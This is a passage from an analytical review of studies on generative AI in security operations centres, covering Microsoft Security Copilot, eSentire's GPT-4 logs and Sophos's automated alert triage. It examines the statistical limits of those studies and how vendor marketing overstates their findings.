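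Other organisations define MTTR differently. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the time from identifying an incident to handing it over to the response team. A SOC that compares its own MTTR with Microsoft's figure should first check when each measurement starts and stops.

A mean is also sensitive to a few long cases. If nine incidents take 10 minutes each and a tenth takes 600, the mean is 69 minutes. If the next month's longest incident takes 300 minutes and the other nine still take 10 each, the mean falls by 43%, to 39 minutes. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on software outages, Davidovič used simulations to show that such averages are poorly suited to judging whether a new product or process has helped. Using data from many organisations reduces the problem but does not remove it.

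To estimate the effect, researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change among adopters with the change in the other group, as in this imaginary example:

| | Mean before | Mean three months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 60 minutes | 42 minutes | −18 |
| Similar organisations | 58 minutes | 55 minutes | −3 |

The estimate is −18 minus −3, or 15 minutes saved. The method allows for lasting differences between the groups, such as one always having been slower, and for changes that affect both, such as an update to Defender. It works only if, without Copilot, the adopters' times would have changed by the same amount as the others'.

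Bono, Grana and Xu found no statistically significant difference in the first or second month. In the third month the p-value was 0.0487, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. This means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 5% of the time if there were no real one. The result implies a plausible range from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half or more. Testing three months separately also makes it more likely that one will be significant by chance, though analysts may well need three months to learn a new tool.

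Bono, Grana and Xu also varied several assumptions in their model to check that the result did not depend on any one of them. These checks cannot correct for unrecorded differences between the groups.

### How early adopters could differ

That is why Bono, Grana and Xu write that adoption is "associated with" faster resolution and do not claim that it caused it. They give the example of a security department that adopts Copilot because its budget has grown.

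Suppose the adopters in the table above spent part of a larger budget on Copilot and the rest on more analysts and a training course. If the extra staff and training alone would have saved 10 minutes per incident, Copilot saved only 5 of the 15 minutes. The calculation would still attribute all 15 to Copilot, because the organisations without Copilot did not get the extra staff or training.

Confounding could also make the study underestimate the benefit. A company might buy Copilot because it was facing more frequent and more complicated attacks. Its incidents would then take longer to resolve for reasons unrelated to the tool.

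Even if the estimate of the average saving among adopters were exactly right, it would be too high for an organisation that had decided against buying Copilot. The organisations that expect to gain most from Copilot are the most willing to pay for it.

### The 2025 follow-up

Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, examined four more measures. For the two that concern security incidents, they started with 378 adopters and looked for similar non-adopters. They estimated each organisation's chance of adopting Copilot from its industry, country, type and number of licences for Microsoft's security products, then matched adopters with non-adopters that had a similar estimated chance. A Norwegian bank was thus more likely to be compared with a similar bank than with an American school. But the matching could use only what Microsoft had on record, so it did not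 account for changes such as a budget increase.

| Measure | Reduction associated with Copilot | Range in the team's other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per incident | 22.88% | 13% to 30%, none significant |
| Chance that an incident is reopened | 68.44% | 19% to 74%, none significant |
| Time to classify a data-loss alert | 18.38% | 20% to 30%, significant or nearly so |
| Time to resolve a device-policy conflict | 54.34% | 38% to 56%, all significant |

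The reopening figure depends heavily on which organisations are included. The main analysis leaves out those that reopened more than 80% of their incidents. This is reasonable, because a rate that high probably reflects an unusual way of using the software. But when Bono and colleagues put those organisations back, the reduction fell from 68.44% to 18.90% and was not statistically significant. With a stricter cut-off of 60%, the reduction was about 70%, but again not significant. Every check showed a reduction, but its size remains very uncertain.

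Data-loss alerts warn that somebody may be sending or copying protected information. The 18.38% saving applies only to correct alerts that staff classified through the web portal. There was no significant saving for false alarms or for alerts classified through other software. The team suggests that once an analyst has understood one false alarm, similar ones are quick to dismiss without help, but it did not test this.

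The result for device policy conflicts is the strongest statistically. These conflicts arise when, for example, two policies require different password lengths on the same laptop. Finding them is a well-defined problem that suits Copilot, which lists the settings that clash. But IT administrators do this work, so the result adds little to the evidence on SOC analysts.

### Does faster closure mean better closure?

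An analyst can always resolve incidents faster by investigating less. Some carelessly closed incidents should be reopened when new evidence arrives, so if Copilot had mainly encouraged analysts to close incidents without investigating them, the reopening rate would probably have risen. It seems to have fallen, or at least not to have risen, which is mildly reassuring.

But an incident is reopened only if somebody discovers the mistake. Suppose analysts wrongly close 20 of 1,000 incidents and colleagues later discover 10 of those mistakes, so the reopening rate is 1%. A tool that halves the mistakes to 10 would lower the rate to 0.5%, if colleagues still discover half of them. The rate would also fall to 0.5% if analysts still made 20 mistakes but colleagues trusted the tool's well-written summaries, rechecked fewer incidents and discovered only 5.

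The number of alerts per incident is just as ambiguous. Bono and colleagues take fewer alerts as a sign that analysts stopped attacks earlier. The number could also fall if analysts wrongly closed incidents early and later alerts started new ones. A change in how the software groups alerts would affect the number too.

Mean time to resolution (MTTR) excludes unresolved incidents. The 2025 paper cites an estimate that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved. If Copilot freed analysts to resolve more of them, MTTR might not reflect the benefit, even if it were large. MTTR could even rise if the additional incidents were difficult.

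A SOC could learn more by having senior analysts recheck a random sample of closed incidents without knowing who had used Copilot. This would take time, but even 200 cases would give better evidence about quality than the reopening rate.

### Trials of Microsoft's agents

Since 2025 Microsoft has added agents, which carry out a task with less prompting from the operator. Bono, Cheng and Lozano tested one that helps manage the rules on who may log in and from where, in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025). Among 162 identity administrators, those with the agent were 48% more accurate and, when accuracy was held equal, finished 43% faster.

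A trial of the Phishing Triage Agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious, is more relevant to a SOC. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 analysts queues of 25 emails drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Eleven of the 93 were malicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. Another got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI was involved, and a control group got them in random order.

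In Bono's main result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. 83% of that gain comes from the assumption that analysts never open emails the agent has judged harmless, which is how the product works.

The figure also holds only if the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails, but Bono reports that Microsoft measured both sensitivity and PPV at close to 80% on large samples. At that accuracy, the gain is still large, but it falls to 5 times, or to 3.1 times if 20% of the reported emails are malicious.

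The trial's figures give a rough picture of what would happen to 1,000 reported emails, 118 of them malicious:

| | Analysts alone | Analysts with an agent of 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that analysts open | 1,000 | 118 |
| Malicious emails they find | 93 | 83 |
| Malicious emails that the agent closes unseen | 0 | 24 |

The difference between 93 and 83 could easily be due to chance, and the saving in work is very large. Most SOCs would probably accept this trade-off if they knew about it.

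Bono planted some false verdicts to see how analysts react to errors, and the analysts showed automation bias. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, those who saw the verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. Bono concludes that there is little point in asking people to check the emails the agent has cleared. At a 46% miss rate, analysts who saw the verdicts would still catch about 13 of the 24 malicious emails the agent missed in the example, but they would have to open 882 more emails to do it. A SOC could instead monitor the agent's misses with little extra work by mixing a small random sample of cleared emails into the queue without showing the verdict.

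Bono found no such effect when the agent wrongly called an email malicious. Analysts with the agent accepted 54% of those errors, but the control group also judged 48% of the same emails malicious.

Microsoft has published figures from live use of another agent, the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which searches existing incidents for signs of an attack that other tools missed. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports a PPV of 80.1%, based on 1,088 alerts that customers at 208 organisations graded over 120 days. Tens of thousands of organisations have the agent, so the small group of customers who chose to grade alerts may differ from the rest. Customers can also be wrong about whether an alert was real.

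Customers cannot grade an attack that the agent missed, so Freitas and Gharib estimated sensitivity by hiding some of the alerts in ten complex past incidents and testing whether the agent could recover the missing activity. With a newer language model, the agent found about two-thirds of the hidden activity, and 97% of the alerts it raised were correct. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate.

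### From "associated with" to "leading to"

Microsoft's marketing presents these results with fewer reservations. Microsoft's infographic *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* calls the results for professionals "astounding" and lists the three tasks on which they were faster, but leaves out the one on which they were slower. Microsoft's 2025 sales e-book *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense* draws on the live-records studies and the agent trials.

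| Finding in the study | Wording in the e-book |
|---|---|
| Adoption is associated with 68.44% fewer reopenings, or 18.90% if all organisations are included | "leading to a 68.44% decrease" |
| Staff classify correct data-loss alerts 18.38% faster in the web portal | "leads to an 18% reduction in time to classify a DLP alert" |
| Analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent makes no errors | "550% faster malicious email detection" |

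The e-book also introduces the reopening figure with the claim that teams are "getting it right the first time", which the study did not measure. Microsoft's November 2025 blog post, *Learn what generative AI can do for your security operations center*, says that organisations using Copilot "report" a 30% reduction in MTTR. Microsoft's researchers calculated that figure from system records rather than from organisations' reports. It is a difference between two groups, so no single organisation could have observed it.

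A buyer who reads only the e-book would reasonably conclude that Copilot will shorten their own SOC's MTTR by 30%, even though each change of wording is small and the e-book cites the studies in footnotes. The researchers share some of the blame. After explaining why they cannot show causation, Bono and colleagues conclude that "it is clear that those that adopted Copilot observed a productivity gain".

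The e-book's only figure close to a security outcome is a reduction of up to 75% in "breach-related cost exposure". It comes from a study of Microsoft Defender that Microsoft commissioned from Forrester and, according to a note, applies to a "fictional, composite organization" based on customer interviews. None of Microsoft's studies of Copilot, whether experiments or analyses of live incident records, counted breaches.

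### Outside tests

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments or the analysis of live records. Outsiders would struggle to study those records because Microsoft holds them.

The nearest thing to an outside test is a master's thesis from Tallinn, Yusifbayli's *Use of AI-based security tool assistance for improving the technical analysis* (2025). Nine volunteer analysts investigated staged incidents in a simulated SOC, first by hand and then with Copilot. The 42 investigations by hand took 1,140 minutes and the 42 with Copilot took 469, or 59% less. Practice could explain some of the difference, because the incidents in the second round were the same as or similar to those in the first. Yusifbayli knew the correct answers but reported only the analysts' opinions of whether Copilot had improved their accuracy. Four of the nine used another AI tool, such as ChatGPT, to help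 write their Copilot prompts. One analyst commented that experienced analysts still performed better than the AI.

Tests of other products are broadly consistent with time savings. Dropzone AI (2025), a competitor, announced that participants worked faster and more accurately with its tool in a 148-person experiment it ran with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The association did the analysis, but Dropzone AI supported the project. In a university SOC, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) found that the heaviest users of a different assistant saved 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

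A tool can save analysts time and still lose money. Casoria and colleagues simulated the costs and benefits of language models in a SOC, including the time analysts spend checking output and redoing work the model got wrong. Most of the arrangements they modelled lost money, and only highly accurate models with low set-up costs were profitable. The result depends on their assumptions and is not a measurement of Copilot, but it includes costs that measurements of resolution time omit.

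Microsoft could now produce much better evidence. According to its *Security Copilot* product page, the company is adding the tool to its E5 and E7 business subscriptions in phases. Many organisations will therefore get Copilot without having decided to buy it, at a time that Microsoft chooses. If Microsoft randomised the order of the phases, comparing early and late organisations would avoid most of the confounding in the earlier studies. The comparison would have to include every organisation that received access, even those that never used Copilot, because the organisations that chose to use it would again differ from the rest. Microsoft does not appear to have published such a study.

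## Watching analysts use language models in working security centres

Microsoft's live records show which organisations adopted Security Copilot and how long their incidents took to resolve, but not what analysts asked it. The security company eSentire recorded the 3,090 queries that 45 of its analysts sent to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, during live investigations between May 2023 and March 2024. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) read and classified all of them for *LLMs in the SOC*.

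Using GPT-4 was optional, so the analysts who kept using it presumably found it useful. The logs contain much less evidence about whether its answers were correct.

### GPT-4 at eSentire

eSentire watches its customers' networks around the clock from SOCs in Canada and Ireland. It announced the pilot on its internal Slack channel, and the 45 analysts volunteered. Of these, 24 held the grade that does the first check on new alerts. All but three interns had three to five years' experience.

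Analysts used GPT-4 through a separate web page. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, so they had to paste in whatever they wanted it to read. Company rules barred them from entering confidential data. eSentire logged the queries anonymously and told the analysts it was doing so.

People who volunteer for such a pilot probably like language models more than colleagues who ignored the announcement, and the logs don't cover those colleagues. But the awkward set-up makes the volunteers' use stronger evidence that the models helped, because an analyst under time pressure would hardly keep copying commands into another window for months without some benefit.

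### What analysts handed over

Three researchers labelled each query by its wording, its subject and the task behind it. They practised on 20 queries, then labelled another 310 separately to test whether they agreed. Their agreement on the task label was 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then divided up the remaining queries and checked each other's work.

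The table lists the largest groups of work tasks, with a check that an analyst could make on each kind of answer.

| Task | Share of queries | Typical request | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding or writing commands | 31% | "What does [x] do?" | Look up each part of the command |
| Writing and editing text | 22% | "Make this better" | Compare it with the original |
| Code, scripts and search patterns | 11% | "Write a regex to detect [x]" | Run it on examples |
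| Understanding tools and software | 5% | What a program does | Read the manual |
| Files and malware | 5% | What a file is for | Look it up in a threat database |

Commands are lines of text that tell a computer what to do. Attackers often use the same commands as administrators, and may disguise them, so an analyst has to work out whether a long command checks the firewall or switches it off.

Most exchanges were short. About 41% of the queries were not part of a longer conversation, and three-quarters of the 532 longer conversations had only two or three queries. Some messages had little to do with security. Analysts asked for help with CVs and interview questions, and in 75 messages they only thanked GPT-4.

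Logs are good evidence of which tasks people choose to hand over, probably better than their own recollections. The two largest groups stayed the same when Singh and colleagues removed the most active analyst, and again when they removed the ten most active, so this result doesn't depend on a few heavy users. A developer deciding where to put an "explain this" button could rely on these results, at least for a SOC like eSentire's.

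### Why few analysts asked for a verdict

About 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as "is this malicious?". Of the roughly 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for one, and these came from seven analysts. Singh and colleagues infer that most analysts want evidence and context to decide for themselves. They recommend that investigation tools show the evidence by default and leave out labels such as "malicious".

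Analysts may well have that preference, but the set-up could also explain the low figure. GPT-4 had no access to the customer's network, past alerts or staff list, so it could not determine whether a strange command was part of an administrator's weekly routine. An experienced analyst would have known that its verdict was worth little. Some analysts may also have been reluctant to leave a record of asking a chatbot to do the central part of their job.

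GPT-4 also gave more judgements than analysts asked for. When an analyst asked what a command did, the answer often also identified suspicious behaviour, described the risks and recommended next steps. Even telling an analyst that a command is trying to log in without a password is close to giving a judgement. The 4% figure counts requests, so it is a poor measure of how much the answers influenced decisions.

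In CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from the Australian science agency behind the research, one of the researchers says that this way of working "builds trust" and frees up time. The study did not measure trust or time saved, and Singh and colleagues write in the paper that they cannot confirm that trust was why analysts kept using GPT-4.

### A useful answer can be wrong

Singh and colleagues had no data on the speed or accuracy of the investigations. They also did not grade GPT-4's answers, for sensible reasons. They wanted to study the analysts rather than test the model. The logs had lost identifying details, which made answers hard to judge in context, and many questions had no agreed right answer.

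They also excluded 32 queries to which GPT-4 could not give a meaningful response, in some cases because the analyst had left out the input. These were only 1% of the total, but excluding them removed some of the most obvious failures from the analysis.

A tool that makes mistakes can still save time. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to work out a long command from the documentation. GPT-4 explains it in one minute, and the analyst spends two more minutes checking the explanation. If one explanation in ten is wrong, and the analyst always notices and goes back to the documentation, the average time is:

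1 + 2 + (0.1 × 10) = 4 minutes

GPT-4 is clearly useful to this analyst, although 10% of its explanations are wrong. A colleague who never checks the explanations takes only one minute per command but accepts every wrong one. The two analysts' queries could look identical in the log, and the colleague would score better on any measure of speed.

Repeated use in the logs is better evidence that the model's output is correct when analysts can easily notice mistakes. An analyst who asks GPT-4 to improve an incident report knows what happened and can check that the new version is still accurate. If that analyst comes back every day, the editing is probably good enough. Analysts often ask for an explanation of a command because they find it hard to read, so they may not notice when a fluent explanation leaves out a dangerous option, especially if they then close the alert as harmless and nobody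 looks at it again.

The pilot used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so even if someone had graded every answer, the results would be a poor guide to how reliable today's models are.

### Analysts who stopped and analysts who carried on

Use was very uneven. Singh and colleagues classed 34 of the 45 volunteer analysts as light users and ten as moderate users. One analyst sent about 600 queries. The number of analysts using GPT-4 in a month rose from four in May 2023 to a peak of 25 of the 45 in February 2024.

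Total use grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the first summer to more than 30 a day in early 2024. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have used GPT-4 because it was new or convenient. Novelty alone would not easily explain ten months of growth. New users kept joining and could have contributed to it, but by early 2024 most queries came from analysts who had used GPT-4 before, and 11 analysts accounted for much of the increase.

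The researchers looked more closely at two groups of light users. Thirteen analysts used GPT-4 for only one or two months. Nine of them showed no sign of frustration, and may simply have had no further need for it. Three stopped after something that looked like a problem:

- One received two wrong answers in a row, the last of them a misclassification.
- Another stopped immediately after GPT-4 refused a request.
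- The other had repeatedly asked which version of the model was running.

Six other light users kept using GPT-4 for four to eight months. Two of them continued after seeing apparent errors. Singh and colleagues suggest that these users found it useful enough to tolerate occasional mistakes.

That is plausible, but the numbers are very small and nobody interviewed the analysts. A person may stop using a tool because of a bad answer, a change of duties or a holiday. The more careful analysts may also have been the ones who stopped. Analysts discover that an answer is wrong by checking it, so those who check most will find the most errors. If some of them stop using the tool as a result, the remaining users will, on average, be more satisfied and less likely to check. Use could then grow while checking declines. We cannot tell from the logs whether this happened, but the possibility is a reason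 not to treat the most loyal users as the best judges of accuracy.

### A second analysis of the same pilot

Lochner and Keplinger (2025), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, used software to sort queries from the same eSentire deployment. Both had worked at eSentire, and Lochner also co-wrote the study by Singh and colleagues.

They tried two methods. The first grouped queries that used similar language and produced 90 topics with labels such as "command does do what", which a person had to interpret. For the second, they gave GPT-4 the queries in blocks of about 100 and asked it to propose 12 uses for each block. GPT-4 then reduced the 456 suggestions to 20 and assigned every query to one of them or to "other".

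The second method put 29% of the queries under command-line operations, close to the 31% that Singh and colleagues found by hand. Lochner and Keplinger also report that about 40% of use concerned understanding complex strings of text. The first method's largest cluster, mostly requests to explain commands, also makes up 40%, but only of the 2,588 queries that the software placed in a cluster. It makes up 28% of all 3,787 queries in their data.

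The agreement between people and software makes the classification more credible, but both teams studied the same 45 people, so the result is no more general. It is also unclear how closely the two sets of logs match. Lochner and Keplinger report about 660 more queries than Singh and colleagues. Lochner and Keplinger also describe a ten-month period, but the dates they give span only five months.

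Lochner and Keplinger infer more from use than Singh and colleagues do. They describe the analysts as having "developed sufficient trust" in GPT-4, and say such models succeed because they are good enough to earn that trust. They also assume that an analyst who asks about a command could probably have understood it unaided. If so, the analyst could check the answer, and continued use would be decent evidence of quality. But they did not test any analysts, and some of the people pasting in commands were interns or junior staff who may still have been learning.

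### Six months inside a corporate SOC

A log contains what an analyst typed, but not what happened before or afterwards. In eSentire's data, analysts typically returned to GPT-4 after one or two hours, and one conversation of 37 queries lasted 12 days. The researchers could only guess what the analysts were doing in between.

Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues observed more of that work for *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (2026). In 2025 two graduate students joined the SOC of a large company for six months. They spent the first month observing and talking to staff, then handled alerts themselves. The whole team worked remotely, so the students watched through video meetings and shared screens. A member of the organisation introduced and vouched for them until colleagues knew them well enough to deal with them directly.

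Much of the observed delay came from waiting for people. To close an alert, an analyst often had to ask an employee whether they had performed a particular action. The employee might be busy, in another time zone or unable to follow the technical question. Getting a command explained faster would not have shortened that wait. Sometimes the analyst had to lock the account while waiting, and the alert later turned out to be false.

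Analysts also had difficulty searching the logs. The company's security platform had its own query language, and its manual did not cover the more advanced searches that analysts needed. If they could not write a suitable query in a reasonable time, they gave up and asked the employee. At eSentire, about 4% of the queries to GPT-4 were about searches and data processing. The records there do not show whether the resulting searches worked, or whether the analyst messaged someone instead.

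The information was also scattered across more than ten tools and data sources, and analysts had never written down much of the procedure for combining them. This became obvious when the students built an assistant to help write queries. The platform's vendor already offered one, but it worked poorly because the vendor was not allowed to see some of the company's data. The students' version needed internal documents describing how analysts investigated each kind of alert, and most of those documents did not exist. Analysts were willing to talk about their methods, but writing them down stalled until the SOC's director required it.

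Nobody had asked for the query assistant. The students saw the need for it only after struggling with the query language themselves, and analysts later valued it highly. One said that better queries gave them more data and reduced the need to contact employees. If that is right, the assistant saved time by reducing the wait for employees to reply, a benefit that neither a count of queries nor a laboratory exercise would reveal.

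The evidence that the tools worked is much weaker than the evidence about the problems. The students had built the tools themselves, and they judged them on feedback from analysts who had helped with the design and had come to like the project. A month after leaving, the students asked three analysts whether the tools were still in use, and two said yes. One explained, "We use these things, when we need to use it". Hahn and colleagues take this as a sign of healthy, occasional use rather than dependence. They may be right, but this is one person's remark, and the paper gives no usage logs to compare it with.

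The team also did not measure whether the tools' answers were correct. This would have been difficult for the tool that analyses the root causes of serious incidents, because the company seldom wrote formal reports on such incidents and the students had few finished analyses to test it against.

### What practitioners wrote on Reddit

The logs and the fieldwork each cover a single company. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, covered a much wider range of workplaces by analysing 892 posts on Reddit, an online discussion site, from December 2022 to September 2025. Nearly all came from one large cybersecurity forum. The researchers labelled the opinions in the posts by topic:

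| Topic | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

Posters were mostly positive about what language models can do and almost entirely negative about their reliability. Someone can hold both views, like the analyst who checks every command. Several posters described working that way, letting the model draft or suggest while they made the decision.

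The ratio of 3 to 55 is not an error rate, because people rarely post to report that a tool gave a correct answer. Nath and colleagues also put some praise for accuracy in another row, counting 18 posts about removing false alarms under what the tools can do. If they had counted those posts under reliability, the gap between the two rows would be smaller but still large.

One poster complained that after their employer replaced an automation system with a language model, the team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Another reported that a model had cut the time to assess an alert from about 45 minutes to less than two. Nobody can verify either figure, but both could be accurate, since the posters used different tools for different work.

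The forum posts also include some reasons for giving up on a tool, which eSentire's logs don't record. In 20 posts, people said they or their organisations had tried a tool, such as Security Copilot, and decided against it, mainly because of poor performance or cost. Vendors have little reason to publish such cases. A paid product is a harder test of value than eSentire's free web page because a SOC manager has to decide whether the benefit is worth the money.

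Nath and colleagues also found a shift from curiosity to use. Among posts that mentioned adoption, the share describing active use rose from 27% in the year to September 2024 to 58% in the following year. The direction is believable, but the 27% is seven of 26 posts, and the share in the period before that year was 34% (12 of 35 posts).

Reddit has its own biases. Its users tend to be more interested in new technology than the average analyst, and the researchers searched for threads about AI, so people with no opinion on the subject are largely missing. The researchers could not confirm anyone's job, so a vendor's employee could pose as a satisfied customer, or a student as an analyst. They also counted posts rather than people, so someone who posts often can count several times.

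It is therefore encouraging that the forum posts and the eSentire logs point to similar tasks. Among posts describing active use, 28% were about scripts and queries, 26% about reports, and 18% about assessing and responding to alerts. The volunteers at one company and the forum users differ in many ways, but both mostly used language models for small jobs under their own control.

### Judgement, habit and convenience

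Sustained use can reasonably be treated as skilled people's judgement that a tool is valuable. eSentire's analysts knew their work, had other tools and could ignore GPT-4 without penalty. Those who kept using it did so for months, for particular tasks, even though they had to copy text between windows. They had many chances to compare its answers with what they later learned from an investigation. An outside researcher grading the same answers without that context might well judge them less accurately than the analysts did.

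Analysts get poor feedback and may never learn that they closed a real attack as harmless. They can therefore come to rely on a tool out of habit and convenience, because it is quick, pleasant and always available, and because asking it is less embarrassing than asking a senior colleague. The novices in Microsoft's experiment greatly overestimated the time Security Copilot had saved them, so users' impressions can be wrong even about something as simple as time.

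A model's confident tone may add to the effect. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), by several researchers who also studied eSentire's logs, examined how non-experts used language models to detect phishing emails and network intrusions. People accepted suggestions more readily when the model seemed confident, whether or not it was right. Professional analysts should be harder to mislead, though probably not when they are reading a command they do not understand.

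Use of language models may also be less voluntary than it looks. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Participants were keen to adopt language models, but said competitive pressure left them few alternatives. Where managers or customers expect a SOC to use AI, adoption partly reflects that expectation.

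Most of the same practitioners valued language models for repetitive work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They had begun to worry less about false alarms and more about people missing attacks because they relied too heavily on a model. Thurner and colleagues recruited only people who had used language models, so the caution comes from people who had tried them. Some of it may be out of date, since the interviews began almost two years ago.

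An analyst can keep using a language model out of both judgement and habit. For editing, where the user can see the result, sustained use should count as a judgement of quality. For explaining commands, it shows that analysts found the answers helpful, but a SOC that wants to know how often the answers are right has to grade a random sample, as it could with closed incidents. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) took a step towards this in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, where they evaluated summaries that a language model had helped to write about real incidents.

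CSIRO plans a follow-up that will compare two years of eSentire's logs with analysts' own accounts. This should help explain why some analysts stopped using the model and others continued. It will not show how many of the model's answers were wrong unless somebody also grades them.

eSentire has already moved on to a more ambitious tool. eSentire says the findings inspired Atlas AI, a system of several AI agents that carries out a preliminary investigation in under seven minutes, a job that used to take more than five hours. That is a large step from a pilot in which analysts mostly asked for short explanations and help with wording. According to Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, a customer story from the company whose model eSentire uses, the tool matched the conclusions of top analysts in 95% of 1,000 investigations. Unlike a count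 of queries, this figure does concern the quality of the answers, but it measures agreement with analysts who can themselves be wrong.

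## Automatic alert triage: who decides whether the tool was right

Agreement with analysts is also the usual measure of triage tools, which rank a SOC's alerts or close them before anyone looks. At eSentire, GPT-4's wrong answers reached an analyst who might notice them. But if a triage tool wrongly closes an alert, the SOC may notice only that the queue is shorter.

Sophos, which sells security software and monitors other companies' networks, has published unusually detailed results for an automatic triage tool. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes how the tool works and how it performed in live use.

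### How AACT learns from analysts

A Sophos analyst who takes an alert seriously adds it to an investigation, which goes to the customer with advice on what to do. The analyst closes other alerts as harmless. AACT predicts which of the two the analyst would choose:

1. It assigns each new alert to a category, such as an unfamiliar sign-in, and notes the accounts and computers involved.
2. It looks up how often analysts investigated that category over the past day, week and month, both at this customer and at all customers. It does the same for alerts about the same accounts and computers, and checks how long ago the customer last had an alert of this kind.
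3. A model made of many small decision trees turns these figures into a probability that an analyst would investigate.
4. If the probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert. Otherwise the alert joins the queue with a score from 0 to 10 and the main reasons for it.
5. The analyst's decision updates the counts within five minutes.

This lets AACT adapt quickly. If analysts investigate an alert about one employee's account in the morning, later alerts about that account will score higher that day, without anyone retraining the model. But AACT has few inputs about the attack itself. It mostly repeats what analysts did with similar alerts, and the customer's recent investigation rates influenced its scores the most.

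### Six months in a live SOC

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 1.36%. To measure it, they had AACT send analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed. The sample also supplied training data, because Sophos doesn't train the model on alerts that AACT closed by itself. Otherwise the model would learn from its own decisions.

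The paper does not make clear what the 1.36% is a share of. Elsewhere, it defines the false-negative rate as the share of alerts deserving investigation that the tool closes. In the six months of evaluation data, analysts investigated about 162,000 alerts and AACT closed about 729,000. By that definition, roughly 2,200 of the closures would be wrong, or one in 330. But a sample of closed alerts directly measures the share of closures that are wrong. If that share is 1.36%, about 9,900 closures would be wrong. The team says the rate works out at less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week.

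The sampling method adds to the doubt because Sophos sampled the alert categories equally. This helps find odd failures in rare categories, but the results then need to be weighted by the size of each category. Suppose 9,900 closed alerts belong to a common category with a 0.1% error rate, and 100 belong to a rare one with a 10% error rate. The overall error rate is about 0.2%, but equal samples from the two would give an unweighted estimate of about 5%. Turcotte and colleagues do not state whether they weighted the results, how many alerts they sampled or whether the reviewers could see AACT's score.

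Most of the known misses seem to have done little harm. In all but two cases, the same security event set off other alerts that AACT passed on to analysts. Both exceptions happened because analysts had mislabelled alerts. Sophos's experts accepted the miss rate partly because analysts make more mistakes as their queues grow.

The team also tested AACT on public data from simulated attacks, where the right answers were known. It removed 95% of the alerts and missed 9% of the malicious ones, although the researchers had given it correct verdicts instead of analysts' decisions, which can be wrong. Those alerts were much rawer than Sophos's, so the 9% is not an estimate of the live system's miss rate. A simple rule based on how often each category of alert had proved malicious missed 12%, so much of AACT's performance came from the verdicts it was given rather than from the model.

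### A perfect score for copied mistakes

In live use, an analyst's verdict stands in for ground truth. Suppose a SOC gets 1,000 alerts, 50 of them from real attacks. Analysts investigate 100 alerts, including 40 of the 50. They close the other ten because they involve a backup account that has caused false alarms for years, and nobody realises that an attacker now controls it. A tool trained on these decisions copies all of them, including the ten mistakes.

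| | Judged by analysts' verdicts | Judged by the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 80% |
| PPV | 100% | 40% |

A tool that flagged the same 100 alerts plus the ten from the backup account would catch every attack, but its PPV against the analysts' verdicts would drop to 91%. A buyer comparing the two tools on past decisions would therefore pick the one that misses ten attack alerts.

Now the SOC lets the first tool close alerts on its own. Analysts no longer see the backup account's alerts, so they have no chance to change their minds about them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the right answer is never recorded for cases that a person or a tool decided not to examine. The SOC could send some of the closed alerts back for checking, as Sophos does. But if the same analysts check them with the same information, they will probably close the ten alerts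 again, and the tool will pass its audit.

AACT shows its score beside each alert that reaches an analyst, so automation bias can affect the verdict, as it did in Bono's phishing trial. The verdict then counts as confirmation that the score was right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, as most corrections during an analyst's shift do.

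Analysts' verdicts may be too unreliable to show whether a tool was right, even when the tool hasn't influenced them. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate alerts, roughly estimates that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of real attacks when they are short of time and information. If analysts miss 10% to 15% of attacks, a tool's agreement with them cannot establish that it misses only 1.36%. Sophos's labels should be more reliable, because customers report many of the mistakes and Sophos corrects them before retraining the model.

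### Customers' grades at Microsoft

Copilot Guided Response, a part of Security Copilot, leaves the decision to the analyst. It recommends grading each incident as a true positive, a false positive or a "benign positive" (roughly, a correct detection of harmless activity). It also lists similar past incidents and suggests actions such as isolating a computer. Freitas, Gharib and colleagues (2024) trained and tested it on grades that customers' analysts had given, and call those grades "ground truth" in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*.

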